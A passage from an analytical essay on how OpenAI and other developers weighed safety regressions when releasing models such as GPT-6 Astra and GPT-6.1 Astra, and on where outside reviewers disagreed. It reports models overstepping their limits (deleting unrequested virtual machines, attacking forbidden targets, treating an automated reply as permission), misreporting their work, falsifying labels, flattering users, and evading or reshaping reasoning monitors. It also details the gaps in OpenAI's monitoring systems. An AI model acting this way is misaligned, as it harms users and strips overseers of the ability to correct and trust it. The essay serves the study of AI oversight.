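- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
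- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the two models on lightweight benchmarks that measure dangerous abilities relevant to the risk. On every benchmark, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk. The new model also fails the comparison if the company foresees a materially different way for the harm to happen, or knows of a difference between the models that would be likely to increase the risk.

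A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk, and the company doesn't have to give independent external evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly Model Report updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference model or carry out the work it skipped.

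The rule suits a smaller or slightly revised model much better than a new flagship. Astra could hardly have qualified under it for cyberattacks with Sol as the reference, because Astra's hacking scores were much higher. Its lower monitorability would probably also have ruled it out for loss of control. A model that refuses far more jailbreaks than its predecessor can still need the full process, because better refusals don't cancel out a rise in dangerous ability.

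The Code requires the older model to have an acceptable level of risk, which avoids one weakness of using a predecessor as the standard. But companies mostly judge for themselves what is acceptable, and models from before the Code can qualify without having gone through its assessment. Also, if a company used each version as the reference for the next, increases in risk small enough to disregard could add up. A company can avoid this by keeping the same reference for several releases.

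### OpenAI's undefined limit on monitorability

Astra's system card seems to contain the start of a fixed standard for monitorability. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It did not define the limit, but promised to share more about its approach in the coming months.

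OpenAI justified releasing Astra, despite its lower monitorability, mainly by comparing its behaviour with Sol's. But better behaviour in tested situations doesn't show how much monitorability a developer needs to catch the failures its tests miss.

A usable limit would have to specify what the monitor can see. Averaged across OpenAI's tests, Astra was less monitorable than Sol when the monitor saw the model's reasoning, with or without its actions, but more monitorable when the monitor saw only its actions. A limit based only on actions would have counted Astra as an improvement, even though in one group of runs it did better because it hid stolen figures more clumsily than Sol did, not because it was less inclined to hide them.

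The limit would also have to specify how much the model reasons. Much of Astra's decline came from writing shorter reasoning, or almost none, and the gap with Sol narrowed when both models wrote longer reasoning. At medium effort, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower on almost every test. A developer that applied the limit at long reasoning lengths might approve a model that its monitors could barely follow in everyday use.

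The word "further" also matters because it makes Astra the new baseline. The rate at which models obeyed orders to reshape their written reasoning had already risen from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. If OpenAI counted only losses after Astra, it would ignore both increases.

OpenAI has reasons not to fix a number too early. It is still developing its measures, and models trained to meet a numerical target might learn to write reassuring reasoning instead of honest reasoning. Its exception for new evidence of alignment is also sensible in principle. Monitorability is useful only for finding out how a model behaves, so a developer with a better way to do that could accept less monitorability.

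But OpenAI could have published a provisional limit and revised it openly. It could base one on its sabotage tests, in which it told Astra to carry out a hidden task such as disabling monitoring. Astra almost never escaped a sensitive monitor that was designed for the test and could see everything Astra wrote and did. It sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from giving an incident the top priority, which alerts the security team at once. OpenAI could set a maximum rate for each kind of escape and say what it would do if a model exceeded it. Without a limit set in advance, OpenAI can decide that a result is acceptable after seeing it.

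OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to a fixed standard but doesn't set one. Its second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and they describe capabilities but don't give a score at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning was "progressively diminishing", and that confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit AI progress. Pachocki also wanted commitments like the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In November, OpenAI said it evaluated monitorability during training and before deployment, and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra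 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders still can't tell from this where OpenAI's limit on monitorability lies.

### Whether equal scores mean lost ground

GPT-6.2 Astra, the next Astra model released to the public, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time and the challenge grows.

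Growing evaluation awareness can make a test misleading even if the score stays the same. For example, an old and a new model might both fail 4% of tests overall but behave perfectly in the tests they recognise. If the old model recognises 20% of tests and the new one 60%, their failure rates on unrecognised tests are 5% and 10%. Nobody knows how much GPT-6.2 Astra's greater evaluation awareness affected its behaviour.

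Mowshowitz's second reason holds even if the tests are accurate. If a stronger model fails as often as its predecessor, but its average failure does three times as much damage, the expected harm triples.

The best reply is that safeguards can improve along with capability. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for GPT-6.2 Astra and restricted access to the versions that refuse fewer hacking requests. If each failure does twice as much damage but the safeguards let through only a third as many, total harm falls by a third. Equal scores are also less worrying when the failures are mild. An overstated test result harms a user about as much whether or not the model has become better at hacking, unless the user now checks its work less. A model that is somewhat less safe than its predecessor may still be well within a fixed standard, if the predecessor was far safer than the standard required.

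This reply is convincing for access limits and for monitors that can judge an action without the model's written reasoning, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results make it less convincing for safeguards that rely on that reasoning. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects this to be temporary. To show that equal scores mean equal safety, OpenAI would need to measure how many serious failures get past its safeguards with each model, and how much damage those failures do.

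## What developers did with mixed results

Besides releasing or cancelling a model with mixed safety-test results, a developer can add safeguards, change the model and test it again, or release it and withdraw it if problems appear. OpenAI did all three between April 2025 and November 2026, and gave its reasons publicly each time.

### GPT-4o: released, then withdrawn

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

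In May, OpenAI explained that most of the evidence before launch had been good. The new version did well on the usual tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups and compare their reactions. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so there was no score to support the testers' impression. The company trusted the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

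Approval from users was weak evidence because many people like flattery, and it also contributed to the sycophancy. The update had added a training signal that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of this, honest criticism of a business plan scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while flattery scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight a and the main signal has weight 1 − a, criticism scores 0.8 − 0.3a and flattery scores 0.6 + 0.3a, so flattery scores higher when a is above one third. An A/B test that measures approval will then favour the flattering model for the same reason that training did, so it isn't an independent check.

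OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. Under these criteria, the expert testers' doubts could have stopped the update, although OpenAI did not say how strong such doubts would have to be.

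OpenAI could withdraw the new version because it runs GPT-4o on its own servers, and switching everyone back to the previous version took about a day. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, as Google does with Gemma, can't recall the copies. Withdrawing a model also doesn't help people who have already acted on its bad advice.

### GPT-5.6: released with a known regression

GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer harmless biology questions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI gives it a score of 60.5 on a test of help for clinicians, against 51.8 for GPT-5.5. But in coding tasks it more often went beyond what the user intended. In one case it deleted three virtual machines that nobody had asked it to delete. OpenAI disclosed the regression in the system card, noted that the absolute rates remained low, and released the model.

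A low absolute rate is a reasonable defence if the failures are mild and the rate stays low. However, a model's rate can be low because it behaves well or because it seldom has a reason to misbehave. Sol's rate seems to have been low partly for the second reason, since Sol looked for a way around barriers such as "access denied" messages in 64% of runs on OpenAI's later test of warnings.

If a model overstepped at 64% of such barriers and met one in every 1,000 tasks, it would overstep in only 0.064% of all tasks. If people gave the same model more ambitious work and it met a barrier in one task in 50, it would overstep in about 1.3%. The 64% figure exaggerates the danger, because the test mostly covered low-stakes situations and left out safeguards that would have stopped many of the attempts. But a developer that relies on a low absolute rate also needs to know how often the model fails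 when it has the opportunity.

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, June 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of separate security concerns.

The models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face had no guardrails, so the break-in doesn't show that releasing Sol was a mistake. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It still went on to build several new tests of whether a model respects its limits, and made them central to its case for releasing the next model.

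### GPT-6 Astra: released with added safeguards

According to OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra fixed many of Sol's faults. OpenAI found that, at the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely to leave out that its search tool wasn't working. Astra also did better in the replay of past coding tasks.

However, its monitorability fell substantially. Astra wrote less reasoning than Sol, which gave a monitor less to examine, and it could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI told it to.

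OpenAI went ahead with deploying Astra mainly because it was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, which made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". OpenAI added that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

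Astra's better behaviour is the strongest of these reasons, because a monitor matters less when the model misbehaves less. The point about instructions is weaker, because monitorability also fell in tests where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. In some cases Astra tried to avoid detection merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol did not do. The argument about difficult tasks is sound for now, but it will weaken as models learn to do harder work without written reasoning.

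#### The monitoring that OpenAI added

To compensate, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers. The new system covers nearly all outside use of Astra in which the model acts through tools. It checks the model's reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether the model may continue. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

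OpenAI modelled this on the system it uses for its own staff and training runs, which Help Net Security describes in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should otherwise stop the work. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

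OpenAI disclosed gaps in the external system. It does not cover Chat Completions, one of the interfaces developers use, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through another interface, it can send alerts but can't link one request to the next or pause the agent. It also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so a harmful action may be finished before the system reacts.

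The monitoring may leave customers safer overall despite the regression, because OpenAI had not monitored their use of Sol for misalignment in this way. Even a monitor that caught only half of Astra's serious failures would be an improvement for them. But OpenAI could have put the same monitor on Sol, where it would probably have caught a larger share, so the safeguard is not evidence that the loss of monitorability was small.

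The remedy also depends partly on the property that got worse, because the monitor reads Astra's written reasoning, which reveals less than Sol's did. Safeguards such as sandboxes and Auto-review compensate more reliably because they work whatever the model writes. OpenAI also said it had no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. In that mode, a monitor would have only the model's actions to check.

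Limits on access can be very effective against misuse by people. In a set of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. These limits are less effective against a model that misbehaves while working for an honest customer, which is the risk that monitorability mainly concerns.

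OpenAI described the model's alignment, rather than monitoring, as the main protection in a large public release and wrote that there was "no substitute for this". It also warned that if later models lost as much monitorability as Astra had, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but said on September 28 that it would not. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the decision. The new model was better at finishing hard tasks but worse at staying within its limits and at telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI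 shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as a trade-off. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain as saying the company had to find the right line between keeping a model within scope and having it persist "even when it hits friction".

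The trade-off can arise even if the new model's judgement is no worse. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks. The old model gives up on 50 and looks for another way in the other 50. If 10% of those attempts go beyond what the user authorised, it oversteps 5 times. A more persistent successor gives up on only 10 tasks, so at the same 10% rate it oversteps in 9 of its 90 attempts. To keep the total at 5, it would have to overstep in only about 5.6% of its attempts, so training a model to be more persistent means training it to be more careful as well.

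This explains the scope failures better than the false reports, because a model can keep working on a difficult task and still say truthfully what it did. False reports also make scope failures more harmful, since a user who doesn't know that an agent changed a setting or used a password can't reverse the change or alert anyone. OpenAI therefore has good reason to treat the two together as more serious than either alone. Jackson (2026) likewise called them a potentially dangerous combination in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

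OpenAI withheld only GPT-6.1 Astra from the GPT-6.1 family. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that the company released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of Astra's regression. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it would also keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions.

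Withholding a model from customers does not remove the risk inside the company. ITPro points out that OpenAI's known incidents with rogue agents came largely from its own testing, and OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said that the company wanted its models to be safe both internally and for users, but held the models it shipped to an extremely high standard.

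### GPT-6.2 Astra: adjusted, then released

Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

 

The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so OpenAI had found a way to make it more capable without repeating the full regression seen in GPT-6.1 Astra. This suggests that the extra time was useful, although the model was also more aware of being evaluated, which makes its alignment scores harder to trust.

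Some safety results were worse than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI noticed before release that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and responded by adjusting the model's refusal boundary for high-risk requests. This boundary separates requests the model will answer from those it will decline. If a model declines more borderline requests, an attacker has to push it further to get something dangerous. thezvi credited OpenAI for reporting the regression plainly, but noted that the adjustment only partly made up for it.

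A stricter boundary also tends to increase over-refusal. OpenAI reserved the version with fewer hacking refusals for a small group that it had approved separately, so other researchers may have had legitimate requests refused. A developer that tightens the boundary late has to rerun its over-refusal tests, because the earlier scores came from a model that it is no longer releasing.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might say it had finished a program without mentioning a test it could not run. In the safety overview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes a remedy for the jailbreaks but none for these omissions.

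The omissions matter more because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released publicly after finding that it met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In its analysis of that risk, OpenAI considers whether a model could corrupt the safety measures for later models by giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Leaving out an obstacle is usually a much milder failure than deliberate sabotage, but it can mislead a researcher in the same way.

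### Decisions at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also used a safeguard to compensate for a regression when it released Claude Mythos 5. It added standing instructions to improve conversations about suicide and self-harm instead of delaying the release to retrain the model.

Anthropic had earlier limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations because it was worried about how much the model could do, not about a fall in its scores. Restricting access makes sense for a capability that helps both defenders and attackers, because the developer can choose who gets it. It would be a poor response to a model that misleads its users, since approved users need honest reports too.

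Google attributed the safety regressions in Gemini 2.5 Flash partly to false positives. If a grader wrongly marks harmless replies as violations, the developer can correct the grader and recalculate both models' scores. Without corrected figures, readers can't tell how much of the regression was real.

### Whether the decisions follow a rule

| Model | What got worse | Did it stop the release? | Reason or remedy |
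|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattery, which no launch test measured | No, but OpenAI soon withdrew it | Users in trials liked it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Staying within the user's intent | No | Low absolute rates |
| GPT-6 Astra | Monitorability | No | Better behaviour and added monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying in scope and reporting truthfully | Yes | Below OpenAI's safety and alignment bar |
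| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak resistance and reporting obstacles | No | Stricter refusals |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Conversations about self-harm | No | New standing instructions |

OpenAI does not withhold a model over every regression. It released GPT-5.1 despite small losses on hard tests. It also blocks releases over problems other than the catastrophic risks in its Preparedness Framework. The failures that reporters described in GPT-6.1 Astra were mostly overstepping and false reporting in ordinary work, so OpenAI seems to have applied a further standard for everyday behaviour.

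The two September decisions are fairly consistent. OpenAI accepted lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra because the model behaved better than its predecessor. It rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse, even though by then it had a monitoring system for customers. On this reading, better behaviour can make up for weaker monitoring, but not the reverse. That would be a sensible rule, since a monitor can miss a failure or react too late.

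OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it overstepped more often than GPT-5.5, so it does not fit the pattern. The company may simply have become stricter after the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that it now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases.

GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to explain because it came after the change. It reported obstacles less reliably than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring in some tests, while most of its other alignment results were about the same. So no improvement in its behaviour clearly made up for the worse results.

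Knowing the size of the regressions could resolve the conflict. Suppose OpenAI allows misleading reports in at most 5% of tasks on some internal test. If GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 3%, GPT-6.1 Astra 8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 4%, the company would have applied one standard consistently. But if GPT-6.2 Astra's rate were 7%, OpenAI would have had to raise its limit to release it. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but it didn't specify a limit.

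### Commercial and political pressure

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the decision became public, and OpenAI's developer conference was the next day. Withholding the model anyway is some evidence that the company took the results seriously. But OpenAI still had recent models to offer, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale, and GPT-6.1 Sol was ready for the conference.

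Political pressure would have made it awkward for OpenAI to release a model known to exceed its authority, whatever the company thought of the risk. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and had paused training of its most advanced models. According to Asianet Newsable, a Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on rogue AI that same week. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

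By November OpenAI faced stronger competition. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had launched at a lower price and beaten GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of overall ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index, ahead of Gemini's 60 and behind Fable's 65, and OpenAI cut its main prices by 20%. Another delay would probably have hurt OpenAI's business more than the one in September. The public evidence fits the explanation that competition decided the release, but it also fits the explanation that GPT-6.2 Astra was much safer than GPT-6.1 Astra.

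Companies say that caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage. When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that in February Anthropic had given up its own commitment to pause, partly out of concern about what would happen if one developer paused and others did not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its training pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed early training of new models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

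OpenAI proposes shared standards that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models passed an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability. A shared standard would reduce the advantage that a less careful company gains when a rival holds a model back. It would also suit OpenAI, which has already paid for some of these precautions. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the standards. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

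Outsiders have the same difficulty with the release decisions. They know OpenAI's reasons mainly from its system cards, its blog posts and Jain's statements, all of which come from a company with an interest in appearing both careful and competitive. They may never hear of some decisions, because a developer can drop a weak candidate during training without telling anyone. By OpenAI's account, the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee may review these decisions, and both belong to the company or the foundation that controls it.

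Jackson credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Even if OpenAI keeps making these decisions, it could make them easier to check by running GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of scope and truthful reporting, then publishing the scores and the level at which it would have withheld each model.

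## What outside reviewers found and where they disagreed

Outsiders can check a developer's comparison by testing both models or by comparing the new model's system card with earlier ones. Reviewers did both in 2026 and sometimes disagreed with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI had found the opposite. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, concluded that Anthropic had played down regressions in Claude Mythos 5.

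### What a reviewer needs to compare two versions

A reviewer needs access to both models at the same settings, their written reasoning, and enough time to find faults in the tests. AISI had most of this when it tested Mythos 5 before the model's release in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), AISI reran its tests on the released versions of three older Claude models, at the same temperature and reasoning setting, and could read all of the models' reasoning. A change in the test therefore could not explain differences between Mythos 5's results and those of the older models.

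Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. OpenAI did not give it access to Sol's reasoning, so Apollo had to use GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, as the comparison when it measured how often Astra recognised a test. At the same reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At its maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Apollo had no figure for Sol, so it couldn't tell how much of the rise came with Astra. If references to being evaluated already appeared in 40% of Sol's runs, Astra's rate was hardly higher, and awareness of evaluation can't explain much of its better behaviour. If Sol's rate was 28%, awareness might explain more.

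Astra behaved much better than Sol in one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%). Apollo ran Sol only 100 times, but the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 27% to 46%, so chance can't explain the gap.

Evaluation awareness is also an unlikely explanation. Suppose Astra falsified labels as often as Sol when it did not recognise the test, and never when it did. To bring the rate down from Sol's 36% to Astra's 0.17%, Astra would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. Apollo saw written signs of awareness in at most about half of Astra's runs, so Astra would have had to recognise the test in nearly all the other runs without writing anything about it.

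Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained how false labels would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. Carelessness at the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the 17 earlier falsifications were probably not just carelessness. When Apollo asked Astra about its work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction.

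Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra was often aware of being evaluated and the testing time was short. This seems right for the model as a whole, since Apollo used only six test environments. It is probably too cautious for individual tasks, because a 200-fold difference between Astra and Sol on one task is good evidence that Astra does better on it.

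AISI's work on Astra shows how more time can improve an outside review. The results in Astra's system card came from an early version of AISI's test, in which the model often noticed faults in the simulation. AISI later made the simulation more realistic and improved its tools for detecting when Astra mentioned the simulation, which they had sometimes missed because of Astra's unusual style of reasoning. The card also gave AISI's attack rate only for Astra, so readers on release day couldn't tell that the result was a regression. AISI published the comparison with older models on September 28, 25 days after the release.

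### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's planted-target test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of academic hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in the planted target, where it was easier to reach but still took substantial effort. Sol attacked that target in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of its runs.

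OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, but it reports that Astra showed another behaviour in 0.2% of runs on this test, which would require at least about 400 runs. If the runs were independent, Astra's true attack rate on these exercises would be below about 0.75% by the rule of three. Astra is almost certainly better than Sol on this test.

AISI built its test after agents in one of its own routine hacking evaluations went beyond the limits they were given. According to AISI, this happened in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. OpenAI notes that the instructions had listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

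*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI recreated this kind of situation. A model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and the agent seems to have internet access by accident. Most runs began with a summary of the earlier work, like those agents use to continue long tasks. Other models simulated every response from the network, so no real system was at risk. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted how often the agent tried to get malicious code into software outside the exercise.

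GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did this, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra did it far more often than Sol:

| | OpenAI's planted-target test | AISI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A service beside the exercise | Outside software projects on a simulated internet |
| How the model could know it was off limits | From common sense | From a list of permitted networks that left out the internet |
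| Attacks by Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| Attacks by Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| Developer's safeguards | Off | Off |

AISI's result is also unlikely to be due to chance. The five runs of each scenario are related, but even if each scenario counted as a single run, the difference between Astra and Sol would be more than four standard errors. The choice of scenarios might have been biased against Astra, because AISI singled out ten in which Astra had attacked most often in early testing. In those ten, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. If the 29.2% covers all 100 scenarios, removing the ten would lower Astra's rate only to about 27%, and Sol's rate on the remaining 90 could be at most about 7%.

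#### How both results can be true

The tests give the model opportunities for different kinds of misbehaviour. Taking the planted flag is a form of cheating, and OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks during Astra's training. In AISI's scenarios, the agent attacks an outsider as a step towards solving the assigned problem. Astra may have learned not to steal answers from a test without learning not to attack people who have nothing to do with the test.

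Astra also seems to treat unclear limits as permission. Souly and colleagues reran the ten most provocative scenarios with one added sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the earlier version of the test, explicit limits had reduced them from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. This fits with Astra's clean record on OpenAI's Auto-review test, where the limit is explicit, and with OpenAI's view that misbehaviour in coding comes partly from models assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. But unclear limits can't be the whole explanation, because Astra left the planted target alone even though nothing explicitly prohibited it.

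The models also differ in ability. An attack in AISI's scenarios takes many steps, and a model may run out of time or fail at one of them. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra completed the preparatory steps in three quarters of its attempts and Sol in one sixth. The measured rates would be 30% and about 7%, close to AISI's figures, even though both models were equally willing to attack. The actual gap in ability is large. In a December test by AISI, Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

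Sol's willingness may therefore be higher than 6.3% suggests. But successful attacks do the same harm whether skill or willingness made them more common. A developer should compare how often each model starts an attack to learn whether training improved the model, and how often each completes one to learn whether the model is safer to release.

Astra's awareness of the simulation could also have pushed the two results in opposite directions. On OpenAI's test, Astra may have behaved better because it suspected the exercise was simulated. In AISI's scenarios, it sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target was simulated. It did this more often than Sol or GPT-5.5, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the rise in attacks.

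They still consider the behaviour worrying because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Some of its reasons for thinking it was in a simulation were false. In one case, it said a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, but the fingerprint had the correct 64. A model that makes such mistakes could wrongly decide that a real system is simulated.

The change in attack rate between versions of the test also counts against the idea that faults in the simulation caused most of the attacks. If they had, Astra should have attacked less often in the more realistic version, but its rate rose from 12% of runs in the early version to 29.2%. This evidence is weak because AISI changed several things between the versions and may have counted attacks differently.

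#### What a human could have prevented

In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The test always returned an automated message instructing the model to use its best judgement. Astra treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

If a person had been available to say no, Astra might well have attacked much less often, and its habit of asking would be an improvement on Sol. But people often leave agents to work unattended, and an agent that takes an automatic reply as approval has no real check on what it does. A company can reduce this risk by setting its software to refuse by default when nobody answers.

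#### How far each result goes

OpenAI's tests are the better guide for a company that gives Astra explicit limits and supervises it. AISI's study is more relevant to long, unattended tasks with internet access and vague instructions. OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have blocked many of the attacks in AISI's study, but they would also have blocked many of Sol's attacks in OpenAI's own test.

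Neither result supports a claim about how well Astra stays within limits in general. On launch day, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations showed Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions "overall". That is a fair summary of OpenAI's tests, but AISI found a kind of limit that Astra violates more often than Sol does. AISI didn't test a wide range of limits either, and it found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research without being prompted to.

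#### OpenAI's clarifications

OpenAI revised the alignment section of Astra's system card on September 9, six days after the release. The change log doesn't name any critics, but the revisions address the complaint that OpenAI had claimed too much for its own tests. OpenAI identified the tests it had built after training and explained how the planted-target test related to Astra's training and to the break-in at Hugging Face. It added that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, and that the planted-target test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

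These additions make it easier to judge the 0% result. They also show that OpenAI accepted the limits of that result before AISI published its full study. But OpenAI kept its conclusion that Astra was better aligned than Sol, and the seven-point summary at the top of the card still doesn't mention AISI's finding.

In another revision, OpenAI removed a chart comparing its measures of how models reason about graders and monitors, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. It replaced the chart with examples of Astra's reasoning and a clearer definition of "oversight gaming", which means acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines a test. The examples clarify what the measure counts, but without the chart it is harder for readers to see how the rate changed between models.

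### Simula's review of Claude Mythos 5

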